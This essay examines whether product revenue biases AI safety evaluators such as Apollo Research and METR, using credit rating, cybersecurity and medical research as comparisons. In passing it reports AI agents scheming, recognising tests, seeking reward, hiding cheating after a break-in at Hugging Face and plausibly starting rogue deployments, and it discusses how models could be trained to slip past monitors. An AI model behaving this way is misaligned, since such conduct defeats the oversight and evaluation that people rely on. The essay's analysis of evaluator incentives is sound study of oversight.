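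The evidence on defaults is weaker than the evidence on ratings. Two raters can rate the same company differently, but each company has only one default outcome, so Baghai and Becker had to compare defaults across different companies. The companies that bought advice may have been riskier in ways that every rater missed.

The payments were also small. The median buyer paid about 520,000 rupees a year, less than $8,000 at the exchange rate in the study. S&P's Indian subsidiary seems unlikely to have knowingly risked its reputation for that. Baghai and Becker offer another explanation, which their data cannot rule out. A company that hires its rater as an adviser may learn how the rater's models work and then make itself look safer than it is.

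Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found something similar without looking at side services. Companies that had been with a rater longer had better ratings but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to game the information they supplied or to pressure the rater.

A client that knows a rater's methods could therefore fool it, even if the rater is honest. An AI evaluator would run the same risk if it sold its monitor to a developer whose models it also tests. The developer's engineers would run the monitor every day and learn what it flags and misses. They might then, without meaning to deceive anyone, train a model that avoids the flagged behaviour but still has the underlying fault.

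The gap appeared in India even though the raters there kept their advisory work in separate subsidiaries and CRISIL had a written policy to protect its analysts from commercial pressure. Elsewhere the separation was sometimes weaker. Raters sell "rating assessments", which tell a company how a plan such as a merger would affect its rating, and Baghai and Becker cite an SEC finding that the same analysts did both the assessments and the ratings. Fitch began selling assessments in 2002, although its chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, had said in 2001 that the firm had considered selling them but had seen the potential conflict, because a rater that has guaranteed a company AAA finds it harder to change its mind.

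There is some evidence against a general effect. Baghai and Becker report that Butler and Cornaggia found no significant link between fees and ratings in a small sample of American bonds, though one that small could easily miss a modest effect. In Baghai and Becker's own study, financial companies made 40 percent of the purchases, and among them the gap between buyers and non-buyers nearly disappeared in the strictest comparison, although those that paid more still received better ratings. On the other hand, the raters knew they had to disclose these sales, which may have made them more careful than raters elsewhere.

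### Mortgage debt before 2008

Raters' worst failures were in structured debt. Before the financial crisis, banks gathered mortgages and other debts into pools, then sold investors slices of each pool, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only if losses are very large. For one kind of pool, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), the rater decides how much of the pool deserves a AAA rating. The bank wants that share to be as large as possible because AAA debt is the easiest to sell.

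*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading rater often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its own main model supported. If the model supported $325 million of AAA debt in a $500 million pool and the analysts allowed $375 million, the bank could sell another $50 million of debt under a rating meant for the safest debt.

Griffin and Tang found that the usual good reasons for analysts to overrule a model, such as a fund manager's excellent record, explained little of the adjustments. The largest adjustments went to CDOs whose AAA tranches would have been smallest under the model, as if the analysts were working towards a size that the banks expected. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the most severe downgrades, which should not have happened if the analysts had been correcting a model that was too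 strict.

The raters made more than 2,000 downgrades of structured debt in November 2007 alone, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis*. More than 11,000 downgrades affected AAA-rated securities, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, enough to take a bond from AAA to below BBB-.

Some raters also advised banks on how to structure a product to get the rating the banks wanted, and then rated it. Arthur Andersen faced the same self-review threat with Enron's partnerships. The US Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013, alleging that its business relationships with banks had influenced its ratings. The writer of one email in the case mentioned paying for ratings and asked, "How are you possibly supposed to be impartial????" S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015.

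### Shopping and competition

Ratings can be too high even if every rater is honest. Suppose three raters study a bond and sincerely disagree, with one favouring A, another AA and another AAA. If the issuer can hear their views before hiring anyone, it will hire the third, and investors will see only the AAA. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found signs of this "ratings shopping": tranches with a rating from only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) distinguish shopping from catering, in which a rater relaxes its standards in response to competition.

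More raters might make ratings worse. Moody's and S&P dominated the market until Fitch grew into a serious rival. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used Fitch's growth to study the effect of competition. As Fitch expanded, the two older firms' ratings rose. The ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted defaults less well.

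But Fitch did not gain customers at random. It may have grown fastest in industries where companies were becoming harder to judge, and the older firms' ratings would have become less accurate in those industries even without pressure from Fitch. The effect of competition also seems to depend on which rival gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of government debt between 2000 and 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller rater, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

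For AI, this suggests that funding new evaluators will not make evaluations stricter if developers still choose among them. It could help if customers or governments chose the evaluator instead.

### When does reputation keep an assessor honest?

The raters' main defence was that investors would stop listening to a rater whose ratings were wrong, and issuers would then stop paying for its ratings. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that independence makes auditors credible because their reputations "rest almost entirely" on the quality and integrity of their assessments.

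How much protection this gives depends on the sums involved. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a developer's model, and a favourable verdict would save the evaluator $2 million of business. There is a 10 percent chance that somebody exposes the verdict as false, which would cost the evaluator V in future income. The expected cost of the false verdict is therefore 0.1 × V. An evaluator that cares only about money will be honest only if this is more than $2 million, which means V must be more than $20 million.

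| Situation | Business that a false verdict keeps | Chance of exposure | Honesty pays only if V exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer buys tests | $2 million | 10% | $20 million |
| The developer also buys a monitor for $1 million | $3 million | 10% | $30 million |
| The developer buys tests, but outsiders rarely discover mistakes | $2 million | 1% | $200 million |

Selling the developer a monitor as well gives an evaluator more reason to issue a false verdict, but selling monitors to other customers can have the opposite effect. For example, suppose an evaluator that sells the developer no monitor would lose $15 million in other income in a scandal, which is too little to make an honest verdict more profitable. It then starts selling its monitor to banks and expects to earn $10 million from them, which it would also lose in a scandal because banks want a vendor they can trust.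 V, the total income at risk, is now $25 million, and an honest verdict is more profitable. If the developer also subscribes for $1 million, V would have to exceed $30 million to keep the evaluator honest, so a false verdict is more profitable again.

The banks' money helps only if they would leave a vendor that was too lenient with a developer. A bank that is happy with its monitor might not care about the leniency, or might never hear about it.

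*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a formal model to show that reputation disciplines a rater only when a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the rater is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough. A favourable rating is worth more to an issuer when it comes from a trusted rater, so a trusted rater has more to gain by selling one.

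Mathis and colleagues show that the three main raters gave AAA ratings to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities in the eight years before their study. Their model predicts this, but it is weak evidence on its own, since rising house prices could also have made mortgages look safer.

The sums in the example also change over time. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) find in their model that raters inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value, or when raters expect less damage to their reputation. They think both may happen in a boom. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro say a reputation's value also depends on factors including fee income, the likelihood of default and competition for analysts. During a boom, fees are large, few borrowers default, and an analyst who expects to leave for a bank has less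 reason to worry about the rater's future. AI evaluators are working in a boom now, and developers are competing for their staff.

Owners affect the calculation too. Witnesses told the US commission that investigated the financial crisis that Moody's began pushing its employees to pursue revenue and market share after it went public. They testified after the crisis, when everyone involved had reason to blame somebody else. Still, an investor who plans to sell within five years will lose little from a scandal in year eight, so an alignment organisation that raises venture capital may acquire owners for whom V is smaller than for the founders.

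### Why issuers still pay

After the post-2008 reforms, companies still paid for their own ratings. An American rule of April 2009, part of Rule 17g-5, forbids raters from rating their own work or an affiliate's, such as a structured product they helped to design. Baghai and Becker knew of no other ban on raters' side services and doubted that this one had much effect, because advice on design is hard to tell apart from ordinary feedback during a rating. The SEC recognised that feedback lets issuers adjust their products but worried that restricting it would make ratings more opaque. GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5* reports that the head of the SEC's ratings office later hinted at reviewing the rule's effectiveness.

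The SEC must also examine the raters every year and publish a summary of its findings. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists these summaries alongside reports to Congress on assigned ratings (December 2012) and raters' independence (November 2013). Assigning raters centrally would have stopped issuers from choosing their own, but issuers still choose and pay them. Baghai and Becker wanted issuers or raters to disclose their payments. VoxEU's article on their work, *Possible bias in ratings when rating agencies perform consulting services*, explains that outsiders could then assess the risk of bias in individual ratings.

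Issuers still pay partly because nobody has solved the problem of investors sharing ratings they have not paid for, and partly because most bond buyers are professionals. American corporate bonds were worth about $14 trillion in 2019, and households and non-profits directly held only $937 billion of them, or 7 percent, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. Professionals can allow for bias. Mählmann found that they demanded a discount on bonds from companies with long relationships with their raters. But they did not allow for nearly enough bias in the mortgage market.

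Some investors may also prefer generous ratings. Indian insurers that sell pensions can buy corporate bonds only if they are rated AA- or higher, so a lenient rater gives them more bonds to choose from. When the issuer and the buyer both want a high rating, the rater has little commercial incentive to be accurate. In 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, raised the same worry about private loans, warning that their ratings might be inflated.

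The Progressive Policy Institute also asked whether having issuers pay for ratings offers lessons for certifying the safety of new products. In AI, both the seller and the buyer of a model could likewise want a favourable verdict. The developer wants to sell the model, and a bank that has already decided to buy it may mainly want a certificate to show its regulator.

### Fewer clients and no defaults

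A rater with thousands of issuers can risk offending one of them. India's disclosure rule requires raters to name any issuer that provides at least 10 percent of their revenue, and a large rater may have none to name. If an AI evaluator under the same rule earned 60 percent of its income from five developers in equal parts, each would provide 12 percent, and the evaluator would have to name all five.

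AI evaluators also have no record of defaults. In Baghai and Becker's data, 706 of 18,707 yearly records came before a default, enough to show that some ratings had been too high. No comparable event exposes a wrong verdict on scheming, and a newer model may replace the evaluated one within months. The chance of exposure could therefore be much closer to 1 percent than to 10. At 1 percent, V would have to exceed $200 million in the example, more than ten times METR's grant from the Audacious Project.

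The lack of a track record also hurts honest evaluators. A rater that has been right about company bonds for decades can show investors its record, but an evaluator that has been right about scheming cannot easily prove it. Its customers have to judge it by its methods and independence, so a conflict of interest may damage it more than it would a rater.

Customers can check a monitor more easily than a verdict on whether a model is scheming. A bank will notice if its monitor keeps blocking harmless commands or lets an agent delete a database. Selling monitors to many customers like this is a little like rating ordinary company bonds, where mistakes become apparent and raters have to earn a good reputation. By the reasoning of Mathis and colleagues, income from monitors could help keep a vendor honest when it evaluates developers' models, provided little of that income comes from the developers.

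Close contact with clients is another difficulty. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI, cites a study in which credit rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. Embedded evaluators deal with their clients every day, and nobody has measured whether what they learn makes up for any loss of objectivity. *Outsider Oversight* also describes an audit of Pymetrics in which the company helped decide what questions the auditors would ask. A bond issuer may make its accounts look better than they are, but it has no such influence over the rater's question, which is whether it will repay.

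Researchers could still borrow Baghai and Becker's method. They could compare the results of two evaluators that tested the same model for the same behaviour, when only one of them sold the developer a monitor, to see whether the vendor was more lenient. With so few developers, collecting enough pairs would take years, and the results would not show which evaluator was right. To learn that, researchers could train models with known hidden faults, mix them with sound ones and see which evaluators found the faults. The evaluators would have to believe that each model was a real client's, because they would have no commercial reason to be lenient if they knew they were being tested.

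## Does product revenue change which threats are studied?

An alignment organisation mostly chooses its own research questions, so income can influence which threats it studies as well as what it concludes about them. Money can also bias the conclusions of auditors and credit raters, but someone else has decided that an auditor must examine the accounts and a credit rater must judge whether a borrower will repay. An alignment organisation could spend years studying the wrong threat without publishing anything false.

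Product revenue could draw researchers towards threats that buyers will pay to avoid. It could also change which dangers the organisation publicly warns about and how severe those warnings are.

### What buyers will pay to avoid

Companies will pay to keep their agents from leaking data, but few have a reason to pay for protection against scheming inside an AI developer. Developers have more reason, but they may still spend too little. Apollo Research, in its case for outside checks on training runs, points out that detecting scheming is not central to developers' products and does not set them apart from competitors.

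Suppose an organisation is deciding what one researcher will work on for a year. Work on data leaks by coding agents would prevent 1 unit of harm and earn $600,000, while work on scheming inside a developer would prevent 5 units and earn $50,000. Scheming is the better choice on harm alone, but the organisation also needs money. If it values $1 million of revenue as much as preventing v units of harm, the year on leaks is worth 1 + 0.6v and the year on scheming is worth 5 + 0.05v. The organisation therefore switches to leaks once v exceeds about 7.3.

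A team could put the value that high without being greedy. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $1 million pays for five, who could prevent 25 units of harm by working on scheming. On those figures the team should choose leaks, because it gives up 4 units this year but the extra $550,000 pays for nearly three more researchers, who could prevent almost 14.

The same calculation applies to each new hire, who would also do more good, on paper, by selling protection against leaks and paying for further hires than by studying scheming. A team that repeats this calculation every year will keep growing and never study scheming. It could avoid this by deciding in advance that a fixed share of its staff will work on scheming, regardless of revenue.

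Money is also worth more to an organisation that has less of it. One that will close in three months without new income should value $1 million very highly, because it can't prevent any harm once it has closed. Drift is therefore most likely when money is short, as Apollo's was in 2024.

Hobbhahn argues that work on today's failures transfers to scheming, which would change this calculation. If the work on leaks also taught the team lessons worth 2 units against scheming, the threshold would fall by half, to about 3.6, and switching would be easier to justify. In practice, nobody knows these values. The organisation knows its revenue exactly but can only guess at the harm from a disaster that has not happened, so revenue is easier to argue from when it sets budgets.

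### Alarm and reassurance

A vendor of monitors benefits from alarming the public, while an assessor paid by a developer benefits from reassuring it, and both can do so without lying. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 sessions a day and deceive the user in three of them. The vendor can write that agents deceive their users every day, and the assessor can write that 99.7 percent of sessions contained no deception.

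An organisation with both kinds of customer could please both by being severe about AI agents in general and mild about the model it has just tested, since a general warning doesn't single out any developer. But an honest researcher might write the same way, because it is reasonable to think that today's models are fairly safe and that later ones may not be. Tone alone is therefore poor evidence of bias. What an organisation chooses to study and whom it is willing to annoy are better evidence.

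### The record in computer security and medicine

Cybersecurity firms have sold protection and published threat research for much longer than AI companies have. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) treat it as well established that these firms exaggerate threats to sell products, and ask which victims the firms leave out of that research.

One study collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres, and counted those that covered attacks on civil society, meaning groups such as charities, activists and journalists. Governments often spy on these groups, which can seldom afford expensive security. Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13 percent, discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. Eight tracked attacks that used commercial spyware, although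 Citizen Lab, a university research group, had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

Whether a figure of 13 percent shows neglect depends on how often civil society is a target. Rough figures exist for APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. In one campaign that Citizen Lab tentatively traced to the group, civil society made up 21 percent of the targets, just behind governments at 24 percent. SecureWorks, itself a commercial firm, put the share at 36 percent in another campaign. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority. Shares of targets and shares of reports are not strictly comparable, but two out of 57 is very low for one of the group's main targets.

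Maschmeyer and colleagues blame marketing. A firm cannot easily prove that its protection works, so it shows its skill by analysing a sophisticated attack on a famous victim. There may be a simpler explanation, since firms probably learn about many attacks from the networks they protect, and activists' networks are rarely among them. Relying on paying customers would then have limited which attacks the firms saw, even if nobody chose to ignore activists. A vendor of AI monitors is in a similar position because it learns most about its customers' agents.

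The independent centres are not a neutral standard either, because they concentrate on civil society, a selection bias the study acknowledges. One practitioner, Zeltser, told Cybersecurity Dive that firms sometimes have to concentrate on the areas they know, and that taxpayers should fund government bodies to fill any gap. This is a fair defence of a single firm, but it implies that a market of such firms will leave gaps.

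In medicine, the money usually comes from a company that sponsors other people's research. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects that the food industry sponsored. About 40 percent of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, and 10 percent looked at highly processed food. Exercise does matter to health, so each project may have been sound, but together they directed attention away from what the sponsors sell. *The 'snowball effect'*, an article on alcohol research, cites Fabbri and colleagues for the broader conclusion that industry funding can move whole fields towards commercially useful topics.

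Drug companies may be a closer parallel to vendors of monitors, because they study products meant to prevent harm. The article that describes the food study also cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. These trials did not test whether a competitor's drug worked better, which doctors and patients would want to know.

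The medical evidence has limits. A food company may fund scientists who were already interested in exercise, which would change how much research they do but not what they believe. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* also notes that some studies found that business ties skew academic agendas, while others found no significant skew. Both groups of studies relied on surveys, interviews and case studies, and scientists may not notice what has influenced their choice of topic. For the same reason, even a sincere assurance from Apollo's staff that sales have not affected their priorities would be weak evidence.

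### Apollo's research before and after January 2026

Apollo's decision to start a monitoring team is not drift by itself, because investors would not have given the money for anything but product work. It would be drift if Apollo did less work on scheming inside developers as sales grew, or if it began to call ordinary coding mistakes "scheming". If Apollo judged models more leniently when their developers were paying it, that would be a different kind of drift, towards reassurance.

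Apollo Research mostly published on scheming before it became a company. *A Science of Scheming* lists its main results. In December 2024, Apollo tested six leading models and found that several would scheme when researchers strongly nudged them towards a goal. In September 2025, it reported on a method, tested with OpenAI, for training models not to scheme. The training greatly reduced covert misbehaviour but did not eliminate it, and the results were hard to interpret because models increasingly recognised that they were being tested.

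Monitoring has become a second main subject for Apollo Research since January 2026. Between May and July, it published a research agenda for monitors, the results of its attack on Anthropic's monitor, advice on writing instructions for monitors, and a comparison of how 16 language models scored the severity of coding agents' behaviour. Its leadership has also moved somewhat towards monitoring. The team page lists Hobbhahn, the chief executive, under "Monitoring & Product" and the head of research under "Science".

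However, work on scheming continued. In May, Apollo Research set out two central questions: whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. Customers are unlikely to pay for the answers because those models do not exist yet. In June, Apollo's governance team mapped how automating AI research could lead to a loss of human control. A paper in July found that the reinforcement learning that developers use on real products makes models more inclined to seek reward.

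In the autumn, Apollo Research turned to embedded evaluation. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make before continuing. The claims are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to subvert them, that the model never tried to do so while working inside the company, and that its reasoning would have revealed any attempt. For this purpose, Apollo also narrowed its definition of scheming to a model's attempts to undermine its developers' efforts to align or control it or its successors. If sales had shifted Apollo's focus towards its customers' everyday problems, one would expect the definition to become broader.

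This is good evidence against drift, but embedded evaluation has buyers too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to 12 September. Apollo published three posts on embedded evaluation between 29 September and 1 October, and by mid-November it had an agreement with OpenAI, which offers to pay its outside assessors. So Apollo returned to its original subject just as developers began to want help with it.

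Apollo Research asked for something similar long before there was a market for it. In *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024), published 19 months before Apollo became a company, it called for evaluations before, during and after training, including before a developer uses a model internally. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo had been selling tests of finished models for about two years. Few vendors are so frank about the limits of their main service, although it is easier to be frank when they have a replacement to offer.

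### Apollo's verdicts on named models

Apollo's assessments of particular models are a better place to look for signs that product revenue encourages reassuring findings. Apollo lists 16 of these assessments, from August 2024 to July 2026, and 12 concern OpenAI's models. Six of the 16 came after Apollo became a company.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What Apollo reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 February | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, with near-perfect scores |
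| 5 February | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| 5 March | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking | Low rates of covert deception, deliberate underperformance and sabotage |
| 23 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in comparison models |
| 26 May | Meta's Muse Spark | The highest rate of awareness of being tested that Apollo had seen |
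| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in comparison models |

Three of the four verdicts on OpenAI's models are mild, as one would expect if Apollo were protecting its most frequent client. But the mild verdicts began before the company was formed. In November and December 2025, Apollo judged that two other OpenAI models were unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm by scheming. The models may also have improved, at least on the surface. In its July paper, Apollo reports that visible misbehaviour is falling in leading models, and asks whether they are becoming aligned or only getting better at pleasing whoever grades them.

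The wording changed in one respect. The 2025 verdicts were that catastrophic harm was unlikely, whereas those of April and July 2026 were only that the new model did not look much riskier than others. The more modest claim may be appropriate, since it is hard to establish that a model is safe if it can detect testing. But a series of relative verdicts can obscure a gradual rise in risk. If five models in a row are each 10 percent riskier than the one before, the fifth is 61 percent riskier than the model the series started from. Each report could still have concluded that the new model was not much riskier than others.

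Apollo has also been willing to embarrass OpenAI. The July paper on reward-seeking came from joint work on OpenAI's models. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the embedded pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to say whether models can act against users. An assessor that cared mainly about its next contract would probably have kept quiet, even though OpenAI had agreed in advance that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work.

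Published work is an imperfect guide to how an organisation spends its time. In January, Apollo Research said it was increasing its investment in research, evaluations and governance as well as setting up a product team. That could be true even if the product team grew several times faster than the rest. Yearly staff numbers for each team would be much better evidence of drift than a list of publications. On the public evidence, Apollo has added a commercial subject without abandoning its old one, but it has had a product for less than a year.

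### Hobbhahn's warning to the Senate

On 30 September 2026, Hobbhahn testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI agents that act against people's wishes. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that he called recent incidents "our warning shots" and said that next time "we may not be so lucky". He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring during training, testing and use, and keeping models' reasoning open to human inspection. Apollo sells both evaluations and monitoring, so one would expect such testimony from a vendor that gains from alarm.

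However, Hobbhahn (2025) had already warned in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, two months before the change of legal form, that models increasingly recognised tests. He put the rate at 1–2 percent for an earlier Claude model and 20.6 percent for an experimental one. Apollo was probably already planning its product by then, so its 2024 policy positions are a better comparison. That year it asked for plans to monitor AI systems, and eventually for the certification of outside evaluators, although it had no monitor to sell. But it already had two commercial contracts, so its advice on evaluations was not free of self-interest even then.

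The other witnesses provide another comparison. Chris Painter is president of METR, which takes no money from developers. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, that roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, and that the agents spent days trying to hide that they had cheated.

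Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small non-profit, was at least as worried as Hobbhahn. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) feared that if far more capable systems did the same thing in a year or two, "we may not notice until it is too late". Like Hobbhahn, he said misaligned AI was getting harder to detect. Kokotajlo does not sell a monitoring product, so a commercial motive is not needed to explain Hobbhahn's alarm.

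The two men differed more in what they wanted done. Kokotajlo asked for much greater openness from AI companies. He also wanted the share of computing power that goes to AI research and development to fall from about half at OpenAI and Anthropic to perhaps 10 percent, which would slow the developers down. Hobbhahn's recommendations, as Liu reports them, would let development continue under closer supervision, which would require more evaluators and monitors. If Apollo's income influenced Hobbhahn's testimony at all, it may have affected the remedy he proposed more than his warning. But somebody who has spent years on evaluations and monitors would probably recommend them anyway.

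One exchange went against Apollo's commercial interest. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, meaning that it had already happened. Asked how anyone could monitor such systems, he said researchers had no reliable technical solution, and he called training other models to translate "very brittle". These answers may have done him little harm, because Watcher can still check an agent's commands when its reasoning is unreadable, but he could easily have been more reassuring.

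*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) later proposed that outsiders should also test developers' own monitors, so Apollo's policy advice now covers the field where it has a product.

### What customers and donors each miss

Hobbhahn's point is that customers reveal failures no researcher would think to stage. This also responds to the worry about drift, since theorists working without customers may spend years on the wrong problem. Apollo's early work shows that researchers can guess wrong. In 2024 it tested models for what it thought were prerequisites for scheming, such as awareness of their own situation. It later reported that its tests for such prerequisites were of limited use in predicting results on its tests for scheming itself. But Apollo learned this through further research, not from customers.

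The Hugging Face incident also shows how much customers can miss. The agents organised themselves during a test inside OpenAI, where no outside company's monitor would have recorded it. Researchers need access to developers to learn what happens inside them.

The other reply is that grant-funded groups follow fashions too, as Mawby and Landes complained when they argued for start-ups. If the two largest foundations decided that sabotage was the main danger, many groups would soon write proposals about it.

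This is a reason to distrust donors' priorities, but not to assume that all funding distorts research equally. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that the evidence of widespread and harmful bias is strongest for commercial sponsorship and researchers' financial interests. Its evidence comes largely from industries such as drugs, tobacco and food, where scholars have looked hardest, so less visible pressures from foundations may have escaped study. Still, a company makes money from selling the wrong protection, while a foundation usually gains nothing from funding the wrong research.

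Grants could offset the incentive created by sales, but they might have to be larger than donors expect. In the invented example, the researcher costs $200,000 a year. If a foundation covered that full cost for her to study scheming, the threshold for switching to leaks would rise only from about 7.3 units of harm to 11.4, because she could still earn much more by working on leaks. The foundation would have to pay $550,000 a year, nearly three times her cost, to remove the financial incentive to switch.

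## Does commercial work change what is published?

An alignment organisation can study the right threat and still publish little of what it learns. A developer may refuse a test, narrow it or remove evidence from the report, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may leave things out without being asked. An organisation that sells a monitor also has its own commercial secrets to protect.

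METR is a useful test case because it is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies. If developers still influence what METR publishes, fees can't be the only reason they influence what research organisations publish.

### Tests that nobody runs

A developer can prevent an embarrassing test result by declining the test. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but public funding did not give the institute the power to require the submission.

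Evaluators can test a model without permission once it is on sale, though they rarely do. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers. No company was involved in the other three, which all cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone could download. It is hard to tell from this list whether a developer's involvement softens a report, because three reports are too few to compare with the other 12 and they cover different models.

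Even when a test goes ahead, its agreed scope can leave out awkward questions, as METR's Hugging Face investigation left out training. The resulting report can be accurate but omit what readers most need to know.

A developer can also run many tests and publish only the best score. Suppose it pays for private tests of ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The evaluator has done nothing dishonest, but if it charges for each test, it earns ten fees and has little reason to insist on publishing all ten scores.

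### Who can stop or edit a report

Before an evaluator has found anything, its contract often determines what it may publish. OpenAI's published terms, for example, require an assessor to get written approval before publishing.

METR published three reports in 2026 under quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checks part of a report in which Anthropic assesses its own models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The table compares their terms with those SecureBio sets for all its assessments.

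| Work | What the developer could do | What the evaluator could tell readers | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Veto the review, or redact any part of it | That Anthropic had these rights and made no redactions | Minor changes only; the conclusions stayed the same |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently before approving any | Which redactions mattered a great deal to the conclusions, in METR's judgement | METR dropped some supporting details without marking where |
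| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| SecureBio's standard terms | Identify confidential business information for redaction | Whether redactions affect the conclusions | SecureBio has published its own reports, including one on GPT-5.5 |

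Anthropic had the most power over the October review but hardly used it, probably because the reviewers had seen only the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. They called their review relatively lightweight. The November team had seen internal data that Anthropic's competitors would value highly. An evaluator with deeper access learns more, but it may be unable to publish a larger share of what it learns.

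Anthropic's decision not to veto the review is weak evidence that vetoes are harmless. If Anthropic had blocked it, nobody outside would have read the statement disclosing the veto, so published reviews can only show cases where a developer did not use its veto. Reviewers who know about a veto may also choose milder words from the start.

METR has nevertheless published some severe judgements. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

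METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. A developer's right to redact evidence therefore does not necessarily give it control over the reviewer's conclusions.

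### Four companies and a silent exit

For the Frontier Risk Report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and told METR how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then chose which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

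In its main finding, METR judged that the four companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment highly robust against efforts to stop it. The report included this finding, which was uncomfortable for all four companies, even though they had control over their own information.

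Any company could have left without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. Suppose six companies had joined and the two with the weakest monitoring had left. Readers would have seen a report on four companies, with no sign that two more had taken part, and would have formed too favourable a view of the industry. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under the terms the public would not have been told if it had.

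METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with developers affected both the offer of a silent exit and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It said it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Leaving out a claim that an evaluator cannot defend is ordinary good practice. It becomes a bias if the evaluator is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, and readers cannot check which standard METR applied to the flattering ones. The lack of comparisons between companies does clearer harm. If one company's monitor misses twice as many harmful actions as another's, a customer or legislator needs to know which company it is, and a finding about the whole industry puts little pressure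 on the worst company in it.

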